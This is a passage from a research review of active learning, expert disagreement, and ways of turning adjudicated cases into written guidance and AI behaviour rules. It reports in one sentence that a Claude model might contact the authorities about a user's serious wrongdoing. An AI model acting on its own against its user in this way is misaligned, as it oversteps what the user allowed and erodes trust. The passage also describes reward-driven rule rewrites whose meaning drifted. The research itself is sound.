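| Sentences per minute | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Words per sentence | 12.2 | 27.0 | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Words per minute | 67.7 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 |
| Model's final score | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

A selected sentence took the nurses nearly three times as long to label as a random one, mostly because it was more than twice the length. At that rate, selection saves time only if the model needs fewer than about 36 percent as many sentences as it would with random selection. Selection helped the model slightly with one nurse and hurt it slightly with the other, although the same method had beaten random selection in a simulation that measured labeling effort in words. Both nurses labeled the random sentences first, so practice may even have favored the selected ones. The accuracy of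 their labels barely changed.

The imaginary team will spend much of its time on requests after the first verdicts. Suppose two experts judge every request independently and, if they disagree, spend 20 minutes in total discussing it. Each expert takes 6 minutes to judge a random request and 7.2 minutes to judge a selected one. The disagreement rates below, 16 and 38 percent, come from the Uspanteko study and may not apply to privacy requests.

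| | 200 random requests | 140 selected requests |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 2,400 minutes | 2,016 minutes |
| Disagreements | 32 | 53 |
| Discussion | 640 minutes | about 1,060 minutes |
| Total | 3,040 minutes | about 3,080 minutes |

The selected set has 30 percent fewer requests and takes slightly longer overall. That is a poor result if the team only wants labels for a classifier. But if the team wants to revise its rule, selection may still have been worthwhile, because it produced 53 disagreements to learn from instead of 32 in about the same time.

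Other results range from no saving to a large one. Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012), in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, found that the saving disappeared once they counted the true cost of human annotation. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, reported that labeling English parts of speech took 77 percent fewer hours than with random selection, but they estimated the hours with a cost model, so their result deserves less weight than measured times.

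One remedy is to predict how long each case will take and include that prediction in the selection rule. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) reports that annotation times are fairly predictable from simple features such as the number of words, although people differ in speed. In *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*, Wei and Chen (2019) added such predictions to the method that had given the nurses mixed results. In a new test with human annotators, the revised method reduced annotation time by 20.5 to 30.2 percent compared with random selection. They also noted that fatigue and accuracy, which simulations leave out, affected the results.

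*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) observes that research on active learning still treats the effort each label requires as fixed, even though experts' time is limited. It recommends also making each label quicker to produce, for example by giving experts a tentative machine label to correct. That could work well for marking bird calls, but experts making contested judgments may just accept the machine's answer.

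### Choosing the expert as well as the case

Donmez and Carbonell introduced proactive learning in 2008 for situations in which several experts are available and none is perfect. The system chooses a case and an expert together. It allows for the possibility that an expert will be wrong, will refuse to answer, or will charge more for a difficult case. A simple version of the calculation is

value per minute = P(answer) × information in the answer / minutes required

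Suppose the team can ask either a privacy reviewer, who takes 6 minutes and answers 95 percent of the time, or a doctor, who takes 20 minutes and answers 80 percent of the time. On the tooth extraction request, where the user may be taking blood thinners, the reviewer is right 70 percent of the time and the doctor 95 percent. If there are two plausible labels, each equally likely at the start, an answer from the reviewer provides 0.12 bits of information and one from the doctor provides 0.71. Allowing for how often each one answers, the reviewer provides 0.019 bits per minute and the doctor 0.029, so the team should ask the doctor. On a restaurant booking that both would judge correctly 98 percent of the time, the reviewer provides about four times as much information per minute.

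The team would have to estimate these probabilities from a small number of verdicts. Two signals that are easy to collect may help. In *dopanim*, annotators who scored well on technical wildlife questions identified the animals more accurately, as did those who answered consistently when they saw the same image again. The team could repeat a few requests without telling the experts and check whether each expert gives the same verdict twice.

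*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compares several such methods on real annotations of news articles, consumer complaints and Wikipedia text. Methods that evaluate every pairing of case and annotator need much more computing time than those that score the cases by uncertainty and assign annotators at random. For example, 100,000 cases and ten experts would make a million pairings. But computing time usually costs far less than an expert's time, so choosing the right expert matters more than saving computing time.

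Proactive learning depends on knowing which answers are correct. An expert who consistently sides with the minority on the table-for-six request, in which one guest has recently stopped drinking, would look unreliable. The system would then stop asking that expert about such requests, and the team would lose a view that its rule may need to accommodate.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

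On some tasks, disagreement is mostly error, and combining several opinions removes much of that error. Each animal photograph in *dopanim* has a known species. Individual labels were correct 67.3 percent of the time, while the majority of about five labels was correct 80.7 percent of the time. With two labels per image, accuracy was 67.1 percent, because two people who disagree have no majority. The annotators also gave a likelihood for each species, and weighting votes by these likelihoods improved the resulting classifier in six of seven versions of the dataset.

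Other disagreements reflect different views about what the answer should be. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) reports that up to a third of expert annotators disagree about whether an average online comment is toxic. In the TikTok study, two people agreed on over 90 percent of comments in clear-cut groups, but on only 56 to 69 percent in contested ones. Hakimi and colleagues also found higher agreement on whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy than on whether it portrayed them negatively. More careful reading could fix mistakes about the topic, but it might not settle disagreements about what counts as hostile.

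The two views lead to different ways of combining votes, and Hakimi and colleagues tested their classifiers against both. Dawid-Skene estimates how competent each annotator is and gives more weight to the better ones. The beta-binomial method treats annotators as interchangeable voters and estimates what share of people would choose each label. If two of three people call a comment hostile, and every share was equally likely beforehand, the estimated share is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60 percent. Labeling the whole collection with a language model kept its advantage under both methods, so the advantage did not depend on taking the majority label as the truth.

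A team can partly separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking people the same question twice. In the Uspanteko study, the expert repeated her labels 88 percent of the time and the non-expert 82 percent. If two experts match each other about as often as they match themselves, carelessness may explain most of their disagreements. If each expert is consistent but the two differ from each other, they probably hold different views or read the rule differently.

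#### Selecting people to represent a range of views

When disagreement among experts is informative, the aim of active learning is to learn how their opinions divide rather than to find the right label, and a single verdict cannot show a division. If experts are split 60-40 on a request, two of them will give different verdicts 48 percent of the time, and five will produce at least one dissent 91 percent of the time. The team might therefore get one verdict on most requests and five on those it suspects are contested.

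Whom the team asks also matters. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues for taking variation in human labels seriously and cites strategies, published in 2024, for choosing which person should label each case. These strategies differ from proactive learning if the aim is to collect different views instead of finding the person most likely to be right. They also need a varied group to choose from, and no strategy can recover a view missing from a panel of three colleagues with similar training.

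Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues developed in 2022, lets the person responsible for a decision choose whose opinions count. Stanford HAI describes how it works for an online forum:

1. The moderator specifies a jury of 12, for example half women and at least eight parents.
2. A model predicts how each annotator in an existing dataset would judge a new comment, based on that person's earlier judgments. It does not assume that all parents or all women think alike.
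3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the specification, works out the verdict of each, and reports how those verdicts are distributed.

The distribution can show that a question is close when a single majority verdict would not. If people split 58-42 on the table-for-six request, as in the earlier example, about 61 of 100 random juries of 12 would favor asking for a table away from the bar, 20 would oppose it and 19 would be tied.

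Gordon and colleagues tested the system with 18 moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord. The moderators chose juries with almost three times the share of non-white members in the full group of annotators, and these juries changed 14 percent of the decisions on toxicity. The choice of jury therefore affects decisions, though it does not necessarily improve them. The system also predicts the jurors' votes, and its predictions may be poor for a kind of request that no annotator has seen. A team with five experts and a new rule has too little data to build such a system, but it can decide openly who should be on its panel and record who favored each verdict.

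### Model uncertainty as a predictor of human disagreement

The team could use a model's uncertainty to find contested questions if the model were least certain about the requests on which people disagree. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. But this relationship can be too weak to use for selecting cases.

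Hachey and colleagues directly measured the correlation between committee disagreement and agreement among the students. Across their 1,000 sentences, it was between −0.09 and −0.15, depending on the measure. If a correlation of that strength applied evenly to the whole pool, the half with the most committee disagreement would contain only about 55 percent of the sentences in the half with the least student agreement, compared with 50 percent for a random half.

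The difference between 84 and 62 percent agreement in the Uspanteko study looks much larger. That comparison involved only the clauses the model was least certain about, where any effect should be easiest to see. It also compared an expert with a beginner, so some of the disagreement probably came from the beginner's lack of knowledge rather than a real dispute about the language.

Both studies used small models trained for one task. Language models might do better because they were trained on text in which people argue about privacy and manners. They might also do worse, because training toward a preferred answer can make them confident about disputed questions. The 2026 calibration studies do not settle this, since most compared a model's confidence with a known correct answer rather than with the spread of human opinion. In 2026, Hakimi and colleagues still treated it as an open question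 whether language models can capture patterns of human disagreement.

To measure how model uncertainty relates to expert disagreement in its own material, the team could give 60 randomly drawn requests to three experts each and compare how the experts split with how its model committee votes. This would use 180 of its 200 verdicts, so it makes sense only if the team expects to run many more rounds or can use the random audit sample. Without such a check, the team should treat model uncertainty as a way to find difficult requests, some of which may be contested.

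### Procedures for reaching a verdict

#### Independent votes and majorities

Of the procedures in these studies, taking the majority of independent votes has the best support. The gain in accuracy from 67 to 81 percent on animal photographs shows that it removes mistakes when a correct answer exists. For a more subjective task, Hakimi and colleagues had a specialist judge 120 TikTok comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The specialist agreed with the majority on 88 percent of all comments and on 96 percent of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. After correction for chance, the specialist's average agreement with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' agreement with each other was 0.47.

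This supports using a majority to label comments under a settled definition. It is less informative about an unsettled rule, because a specialist and a majority can read a vague word the same way.

#### Hiding the model's verdict

Experts who see a model's answer first may stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. The danger is greatest with uncertainty sampling, because it selects the cases where the model's suggestions are least reliable. Baldridge and Palmer tested selection with and without suggestions. When the non-expert annotator saw no suggestions, uncertainty sampling did better than random selection, but when the annotator could see them, it left the model with 9 percent more error than random selection.

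They thought the non-expert might have trusted the classifier too much. His labels matched the earlier annotations about 60 percent of the time with or without its suggestions, so the suggestions did not clearly make him less accurate. But they may have changed which mistakes he made, and a label that repeats the model's own error reinforces that error.

Seeing suggestions barely helped the expert, reducing the model's average error by 1.8 percent with random selection and 0.4 percent with uncertainty sampling. These results come from one expert and one non-expert, but they suggest that an experienced judge loses very little by not seeing the model's verdict. The team can show the verdict after the expert has recorded a decision, in case it reflects a detail that the expert missed.

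#### Discussion and written reasons

Discussing disagreements can show whether they have a simple remedy. Hachey and colleagues had their two students resolve their differences with a senior astronomer and a computational linguist present. About 95 percent of the differences were about where a term began or ended, and hardly any were about what kind of object it named. A written convention could settle most disagreements like these without anyone judging more sentences.

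But the study did not compare discussion with a simple vote, so it cannot show which gives better verdicts. In a discussion, a senior or confident person may also persuade others to dismiss a real problem they had noticed. Recording independent verdicts before the discussion preserves evidence of any initial disagreement, even if everyone later agrees.

These studies did not directly test written reasons either. The closest evidence comes from the TikTok study, whose two-question form let the researchers trace a disagreement to the comment's topic or its tone. The team could similarly ask each expert which sentence of the draft rule decided the request and which fact would change the verdict. Suppose two experts both choose "ask first" for the landlord email, one because pregnancy is health information and the other because a landlord is an outsider. Their reasons would lead to different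 verdicts if the user were writing to a doctor.

#### Recording a case as unresolved

A majority vote between two labels always produces a winner when the number of voters is odd, even if opinion is closely divided. Opinion on the table for six split 58-42, so a panel of three would side with the less common view 38 percent of the time. If the team put the panel's verdict into its guidance, the rule would depend heavily on which three people were available that day.

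The alternative is to let experts mark a request as unresolved. Proactive learning already allows an expert to refuse, but it treats a refusal mainly as a lost label. A refusal can help people writing a rule if the expert explains whether a fact is missing, the text is unclear, or values conflict. A missing fact calls for more context, and unclear text calls for revision. A conflict of values should go to whoever has authority to set the policy, along with the votes and reasons on each side.

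## Experiments that put adjudicated cases into written guidance

Two recent studies used disagreement among models or among readings of a rule to revise written guidance. In one, experts' reasons for their verdicts made a codebook much more useful to language models, but the researchers did not compare disputed cases with random ones. In the other, rewritten AI rules produced almost complete agreement, but some no longer required what the originals did.

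### Revising a codebook from disputed cases

He et al. studied a codebook for describing what mathematics tutors do in online lessons. It has 29 labels, such as "giving a hint" and "restating", and anything that fits none of them counts as "none". Each label has an explanation and may also have clear examples and borderline cases. Two education researchers wrote an early version by January 2026. They spent the next six months labeling tutors' utterances, discussing their disagreements every week and revising the text.

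The researchers then returned to the January version to see whether they could improve it faster. Six language models from different companies used it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers measured the vote entropy of each utterance. They also ranked the labels by the average entropy of the utterances that received votes for them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote the codebook with one of three kinds of help from the experts:

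- **Editing.** GPT-5.6 Sol drafted revisions from the disputed utterances, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed them.
- **Answering questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities and turned them into six questions per label, such as where one label stops and a neighboring one begins. The experts answered 72 questions without seeing the utterances.
- **Labeling with reasons.** The experts read 120 disputed utterances in context, chose a label for each and explained why. They did not see how the models had voted.

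The six models then applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 other utterances, which the experts had labeled together during the six-month project. The table gives accuracy, averaged over eight ways of combining the models' votes. It also gives F1 scores for labels with high, medium and low disagreement.

| Codebook | Accuracy | F1, high | F1, medium | F1, low | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
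| Initial version | 53.4% | 0.295 | 0.546 | 0.660 | |
| Rewritten without experts | 53.1% | 0.323 | 0.519 | 0.674 | None |
| Editing, best version | 53.7% | 0.346 | 0.517 | 0.678 | 0.9 hours |
| Questions, best version | 60.5% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.674 | 3.0 hours |
| Labels with reasons | 64.9% | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.727 | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' final version | 57.8% | 0.429 | 0.581 | 0.667 | About 300 hours |

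Labels with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points over the initial codebook, so the models got about 460 more utterances right. The task was difficult, which helps put the 64.9 percent accuracy in context. There are 30 possible answers, and the experts initially disagreed on 336 of the first 825 utterances they labeled.

Each expert estimated spending 300 hours on the whole project, not just on the final codebook. That time included producing thousands of labels that the team needed anyway.

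#### Why the models needed the experts' answers

GPT-5.6 Sol revised every label when it worked alone, but accuracy did not improve. A disputed utterance can show that a boundary is unclear, but not which side the experts would put it on.

He and colleagues had already seen signs of this in preliminary tests. They tried two automatic methods of improving instructions, both of which treated labels the models agreed on as correct. On a separate set of 586 utterances, the resulting codebooks scored 48.7 and 51.2 percent, below the initial version's 55.0 percent. They also had two copies of GPT-4o debate the 336 utterances the experts had first disagreed on, with each copy starting from one expert's label. The debates reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time.

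Accuracy also depended on how the experts' answers were used to revise the codebook. It was 55.2 percent when GPT-5.6 Sol received the answers with the raw disputed utterances, 56.2 percent with the answers alone, and 58.0 percent with the answers and a summary of the ambiguities. It rose to 60.5 percent when GPT-5.6 Sol could also revise other labels that the answers mentioned, which increased the number of revised entries from 12 to 25. Clarifying the boundary between two labels affects both, so revising only one entry can leave the other out of date. If the imaginary team clarifies when its assistant should "ask first", it probably needs to revise the conditions for "pass on" too.

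Editing produced almost no benefit. Experts who start from a finished draft may anchor on it, and one of them spent only 26 minutes on the task. The drafts may also have been poor, because the instructions for drafting revisions roughly reversed two of the codebook's terms. The codebook defines a "near hit" as a similar utterance that does not qualify for the label, and a "near miss" as a borderline utterance that does. The instructions asked for near hits on which most models had chosen the label, and for invented near misses that failed one of its criteria. The instructions for the best question-answering version and for labels with reasons did not contain this mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence against letting experts edit a well-drafted rule.

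Both experts rated answering questions 7 out of 7 for helping them notice distinctions they had not considered before, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. Labeling with reasons averaged 5.5. They also rated the mental effort of answering questions 7 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for labeling with reasons. A team that is still deciding what its rule should mean might accept the extra effort.

### The effect of selection in the codebook study

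The study supports asking experts for reasons, but it cannot show how much the choice of utterances contributed. Neither the main comparison nor the appendices test a codebook built from experts' verdicts on randomly chosen utterances. The gain of 11.5 points therefore combines the effects of utterance selection, the experts' reasons and GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting.

The researchers chose 12 target labels, four each from the high, middle and low parts of the disagreement ranking. For each label, they selected ten utterances that at least one model had given that label. They picked these one at a time, each time taking the utterance that added the most competing labels not yet represented, and used vote entropy only to break ties. This procedure favors a variety of confusions between labels, so even if it works better than random selection, ordinary query-by-committee, which picks the utterances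 with the highest vote entropy, might not.

Random selection could also have done fairly well. The six models gave each utterance about 2.2 different labels on average, so a random draw would have included many disputed utterances.

The gains by disagreement level do not by themselves show that selection helped. High-disagreement labels accounted for 28 percent of the test utterances but about 63 percent of the improvement in F1 from labels with reasons. They also accounted for about 79 percent of the smaller improvement from the experts' own six-month revision, which did not rely on model disagreement to choose utterances. These labels had the most room for improvement, regardless of which utterances the experts read.

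There is better evidence that disagreement identifies difficult parts of a codebook. With the initial version, F1 was 0.295 on high-disagreement labels and 0.660 on low-disagreement ones. In an earlier check on the first 825 utterances, the accuracy of three models' combined labels also tended to fall as the models disagreed more. A team could reasonably rank labels by disagreement to decide which paragraphs of its guidance to examine, even if it then drew random cases for each paragraph.

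#### What the experts already knew

The experts had completed the six-month project before they did any of the three tasks. Their 2.8 hours of labeling with reasons drew on what they had learned in about 300 hours, so the study does not compare three hours of work with six months of work. Experts new to the material might give less consistent verdicts and less useful reasons. An organization whose reviewers know their subject well but have never written down their rules is closer to the situation the researchers tested.

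Both experts edited first, then answered questions, and labeled with reasons last, with one to two weeks between tasks. The researchers swapped the experts' target labels between the last two tasks so that neither expert worked on the same one twice. But answering 36 difficult questions could have improved the reasons each expert wrote later. One expert commented that their understanding grew and the quality of their responses changed as they worked. The task order makes the 4.4-point lead of labels with reasons over question answering hard to interpret, but it is a less serious problem for the much larger gain over the initial codebook.

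The same two experts also labeled the test set. The researchers withheld those utterances from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not copy the answers, but accuracy still measures how well a codebook reproduces these two people's judgment. That is a sensible goal for a team that wants to write down its own experts' policy, but accuracy on this test set does not show whether other educators would make the same judgments.

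The experts' final codebook may have been at a disadvantage. The experts wrote it for people, but the researchers tested it only on language models. The experts also did not update labels they had already agreed on when the codebook changed, so some test labels may reflect their earlier thinking. The researchers tested the same six models whose disagreements had guided the revisions, so the new codebook might help other models less, much as labels selected by one classifier may not suit another.

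He and colleagues found that labels with reasons beat the final codebook under all eight methods of combining votes. The eight methods summarize the same predictions, so they are not eight separate experiments. The study covered one project with two experts, which limits its conclusions more than sampling error on 4,032 utterances does.

#### A comparison that would isolate selection

To measure how case selection affects the guidance, researchers could have the same experts judge 60 disputed and 60 random cases in mixed order and give reasons for every judgment. The same model, with the same instructions, would then write one revision of the guidance from each group, and the researchers would test both revisions on other cases drawn at random.

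If only one of the two revisions leads to the right label on 20 percent of requests, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy would take about 600 labeled test requests, three times the imaginary team's whole labeling budget. Because He and colleagues already had 4,032 test labels, adding a random comparison group would have taken each expert only about three more hours.

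### Rewriting AI rules until interpreters agree

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton used disagreement to revise rules for AI behavior. They turned the principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a predecessor of its current one, into 56 short rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They tested the rules on 5,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. Judge models read a rule, a user's prompt and the response, and decided whether the response complied.

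The researchers used two kinds of committee. One consisted of five openly available models. The other was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each response 12 times using different methods of interpretation adapted from American law. For example, a "narrow" reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a "broad" reading follows the rule's purpose. An "omitted case" reading treats anything the rule does not cover as outside its scope.

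With only two possible verdicts, entropy is at most 1. It is 0.41 if one of the 12 readings disagrees with the rest, and 0.92 if four do.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues gave an example of why such disagreement could matter. Anthropic had reported that a Claude model might contact the authorities about a user's serious wrongdoing. The researchers suggested that a broad reading of one principle, which favored responses that are less risky for humanity in the long run, could explain this behavior, but they acknowledged that such a causal link is difficult to establish.

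The committees also differed over which rules were unclear, so the choice of committee would have changed which rules a drafter worked on. A rule about recognizing universal equality had the highest average entropy among the five models, at 0.81, but it was the most stable rule across the 12 readings, where its entropy never rose above 0.03. On a rule about opposing torture, the five models were unanimous in 76 percent of conversations, one of the highest rates, but the 12 readings produced more disagreement than on almost any other rule.

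The Princeton researchers selected the five rules with the most disagreement across the 12 readings and tried two methods of rewriting them.

In the first method, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, received a rule and three conversations on which the readings had differed. It wrote ten revisions of the rule, and a program kept the one with the lowest average entropy on 100 other disputed conversations. This was repeated for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement became very small. Nobody told the model the correct verdict for any of the conversations.

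In the second method, the researchers trained the same small model through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for revisions that reduced disagreement without changing much of the text:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how many characters changed. The model received only the rule when it wrote a revision, and the disputed conversations were used only to calculate the reward.

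The table summarizes the revisions that the researchers judged best, all of which came from the second method. The entropy figures are averages over the 5,000 test conversations, and the same model applied the 12 readings.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and similar treatment | Do not promote or condone it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
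| Respect everyone's privacy, property and related rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

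Disagreement among one judge model's 12 readings fell by 72 to 95 percent on conversations that the rewriting model had not trained on. The five different models might not agree more under the new wording, however, especially since they had already agreed about two of these rules in most conversations.

### How agreement can rise while the meaning changes

Three of the five revisions replaced a duty with a prohibition. If an assistant gives a user a requested cake recipe, a strict reader of the original torture rule could say the response fails because it does nothing to oppose torture, while another reader could say the rule does not apply. Under the revised rule, the recipe complies on any reading because it does not promote torture.

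Much of the drop in entropy may come from ordinary conversations like this one. The revision removes a silly dispute about recipes, but it may also change the answer in a conversation that really concerns torture. If a user asks for a neutral description of a regime's interrogation methods, the original rule arguably requires the assistant to express some opposition, while the revised rule does not. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the rule was intended to do, which the entropy score doesn't measure.

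The researchers asked seven people whether the revisions had substantially changed the meaning. A majority accepted all five revisions in the table, but most accepted only one of the five from the first method. In the worst case, the small model turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme, but the revised rule has little to do with risks to humanity.

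This is a warning about giving a model disputed cases without verdicts and asking it to eliminate the disputes. But the examples may not be the only cause, since the first method also lacked a penalty for large edits, and a more capable model might have avoided such an obvious mistake.

A penalty for large edits does not protect meaning very well either. Adding "not" after "must" in the original torture rule would reverse its meaning but change only about 4 percent of its characters. If edit distance is the share of characters changed, the edit would reduce the reward by about 0.008, which a drop of 0.01 in average entropy would offset.

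The imaginary team could make the same mistake. If it changed its draft rule to "never mention stored personal information", every model would probably choose "leave out" for almost every request, and vote entropy would fall to nearly zero. But the assistant would order the pad thai without mentioning the user's peanut allergy. The team would notice the problem only by comparing the models' labels with its experts' verdicts, as He and colleagues did in the tutoring study.

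Telling the judges how to read a rule can also increase agreement without changing the rule's text, though no single reading worked best for every rule. When the researchers told the five models to treat anything a rule leaves off a list as deliberately excluded, average entropy on the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55. On a rule about preferring human control, the same instruction reduced entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, but a different instruction, the "omitted case" reading, raised it slightly, to 0.67.

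Here too, the reading that produces the most agreement may not be the one the authors intended. The team could first decide whether "outsiders" should cover everyone except the user, then state its decision in the rule and check whether the models apply it consistently. If it instead tried several definitions and kept the one with the lowest entropy, the models' usual interpretation of the word would determine its privacy policy.

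### Uncertain cases as examples in a prompt

A team can also leave the rule as it is and put some adjudicated cases in the model's prompt as examples. The model then learns from them without any change to its parameters. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether uncertain cases make good examples, probably because they tested different tasks.

*Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to choose worked examples for prompts on complex reasoning questions. In chain-of-thought prompting, these examples include the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Earlier researchers had written out the steps for eight questions that they composed themselves or drew at random from a training set. The 2023 method measures the model's uncertainty on each available question, and people write out the reasoning for those it is most uncertain about.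 These worked examples then go before every test question. The paper reports that choosing questions this way improved performance.

In the same year, Margatina and colleagues compared uncertainty, diversity and similarity as ways to choose prompt examples for classification and multiple-choice tasks. Examples chosen for uncertainty did poorly. Those most similar to the case the model had to judge did best, and they also beat randomly chosen examples.

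A difficult reasoning question usually has a definite answer, and its written steps show a method the model can reuse. A classification example, however, may contain only a case and a label, and near a boundary the label alone gives little indication of which feature decided the case. Suppose the team gave a model a restaurant booking for six, in which one guest has recently stopped drinking, with the label "ask first". The model might conclude that it should ask before every restaurant booking. It would be less likely to do so if the example explained that the information about the guest concerns another person's health.

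The methods also require different amounts of expert time. With a fixed set of uncertain examples, experts might need to judge only eight cases. Choosing similar examples for every new case requires experts to judge more cases, because any case in the pool could be the closest match, and if only a few have verdicts, the closest of those may not be very similar.

Both comparisons used models several generations old. Current models can follow longer written instructions and often reason step by step without examples, so the benefit of a few well-chosen examples may have changed.

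The 2026 tutoring study offers some indirect evidence about how to present difficult cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook from labels with reasons, He and colleagues warned it that most disputed utterances would not make clear examples of a label. It could list an utterance as a clear example only if an expert's reason placed it squarely within the label. Otherwise, it could use the utterance as a borderline case, with a short note about the correct label or what made the case marginal. This produced the most accurate codebook, but the researchers did not test the rewritten explanations without the examples, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed to the improvement.

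#### Uncertainty for experts, similarity for the model

Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, combined uncertainty with similarity. Their system judges whether photographs of roads, construction sites and warehouses comply with written safety rules. It uses feedback in the prompt as follows:

1. For each photograph, the system looks for an earlier human explanation attached to a similar one and adds it to the prompt.
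2. A model judges whether the scene complies with the rule. If its confidence is low or its verdict changes with the wording of the prompt, a person explains the correct verdict.
3. The system tries adding the new explanation to the prompt permanently. It keeps the addition only if the model's judgments of earlier photographs remain stable.

People explain cases selected by uncertainty, and similarity to a new case determines which explanation the model receives. This division suits the team's problem. Its experts could spend their time on doubtful requests, such as the pregnant user's email to a landlord. If another user later complained to a landlord about noise and the context mentioned insomnia, the assistant would receive the earlier verdict and its reason, but not the verdict on the table for six, however uncertain that request had been.

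The stability check could also help the team. An explanation that fixes one request may cause errors on others, so the team should test each addition on requests its experts have already settled. But the team would have to suspend the check when it deliberately changed its policy, because the system would otherwise reject the new explanation for overturning old verdicts.

Ng and colleagues report that their system saved over 65 percent of manual labeling and performed about as well as a model trained on every human label. This figure is the share of training cases for which the system used the model's own labels instead of asking a person, and it applies to further training of the model, not to explanations in the prompt. None of the baselines they list used randomly selected photographs, so the saving cannot be attributed to their selection rule.

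Their results do show that the wording of instructions can strongly affect such comparisons. Before anyone added feedback, a more detailed prompt raised the model's average F1 from 0.41 to 0.57. Under that prompt, the model had to check whether the rule applied, state its confidence and think before answering. An experiment on choosing examples therefore needs to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

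The safety rules in that dataset were also simpler than most behavior guidance. The researchers had removed clauses containing words such as "except" and "unless" to make the rules easier to judge. The team's draft rule relies on an exception that lets the assistant pass information to outsiders if the user agrees. Many of the hardest requests it covers will depend on whether the user has agreed.

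## Disagreement as a test of published AI specifications

The Princeton researchers measured disagreement about single rules. Rules in a specification can also conflict, and a request that involves two conflicting rules can leave a model with no clearly correct answer. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a committee of twelve models to search for such requests. When OpenAI's models disagreed about a request, they were several times more likely to all violate OpenAI's Model Spec. But this method can't find problems on which the models agree. OpenAI's comparison of the Model Spec with public opinion, published two months earlier, can reveal some of those problems.

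### Generating and scoring the requests

The stress test had five steps.

1. The researchers started with 3,307 values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, which an earlier Anthropic study had extracted from real conversations with Claude.
2. A language model took two values at a time and wrote a user request that forced an assistant to trade one against the other. It also rewrote each request twice, so that the user leaned heavily toward one value and then toward the other.
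3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. For each request and each value, a model described seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6). Judge models, mostly versions of Claude, matched every response to a position on both scales.
5. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value. The larger of the two was the request's disagreement score, and 1.5 was the threshold for high disagreement.

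One request was about whether an internet company serving both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge its rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower rural prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profitability. Suppose the responses of six models scored 5 on social equity and those of six others scored 2, for a standard deviation of 1.5. If half the responses scored 3 on business effectiveness and half scored 4, that standard deviation would be 0.5. The request's disagreement score would be the larger of the two, 1.5. Averaging them would give 1.0 and partly hide the dispute about equity.

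One model disagreeing with the rest rarely produces a high score. If eleven models gave identical answers, the twelfth would have to be at the opposite end of the scale, six points away, to raise the score above 1.5.

The researchers generated over 300,000 distinct requests. Responses from at least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of them. On more than 70,000, the responses differed much more, with some favoring a value and others opposing it.

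#### Choosing a varied set

Many of the disputed requests resembled each other. Two of them, for example, came from parents deciding whether to accept a startup job with 70-hour weeks. To avoid filling the selection with near copies, the researchers used a method called weighted k-center. It starts with one request and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

disagreement score × distance to the nearest request already selected

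Distance is measured between embeddings. A request with a disagreement score of 2.0 at a distance of 0.5 has a priority of 1.0. Another with a score of 1.6 at a distance of 0.7 has a priority of 1.12 and goes first, although the models disagreed about it less. The researchers stopped when the highest remaining priority fell to 0.8, so a request 0.1 away from a selected one would never qualify, even with a disagreement score of 3.

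This method deliberately keeps outliers, whereas density weighting ranks them lower. Keeping them makes sense when testing a document, because an unusual request may involve a passage that no other request does. Garbled requests were less of a concern than in real traffic, because a language model wrote the test requests.

### Results for the Model Spec

The researchers tested the April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) with five OpenAI models. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the entire document along with one request and one response. They rated each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the last two verdicts as flags.

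They were looking for requests where all five responses were flagged. If five models try different approaches and none clearly complies, the document may not allow any good answer. The last column of the table shows how many such requests the imaginary team's experts could expect to find with their 200 adjudications.

| Requests | All five responses flagged | Expected among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 2 |
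| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% | 10 |
| Lowest level of disagreement | 0.7% | 1 |
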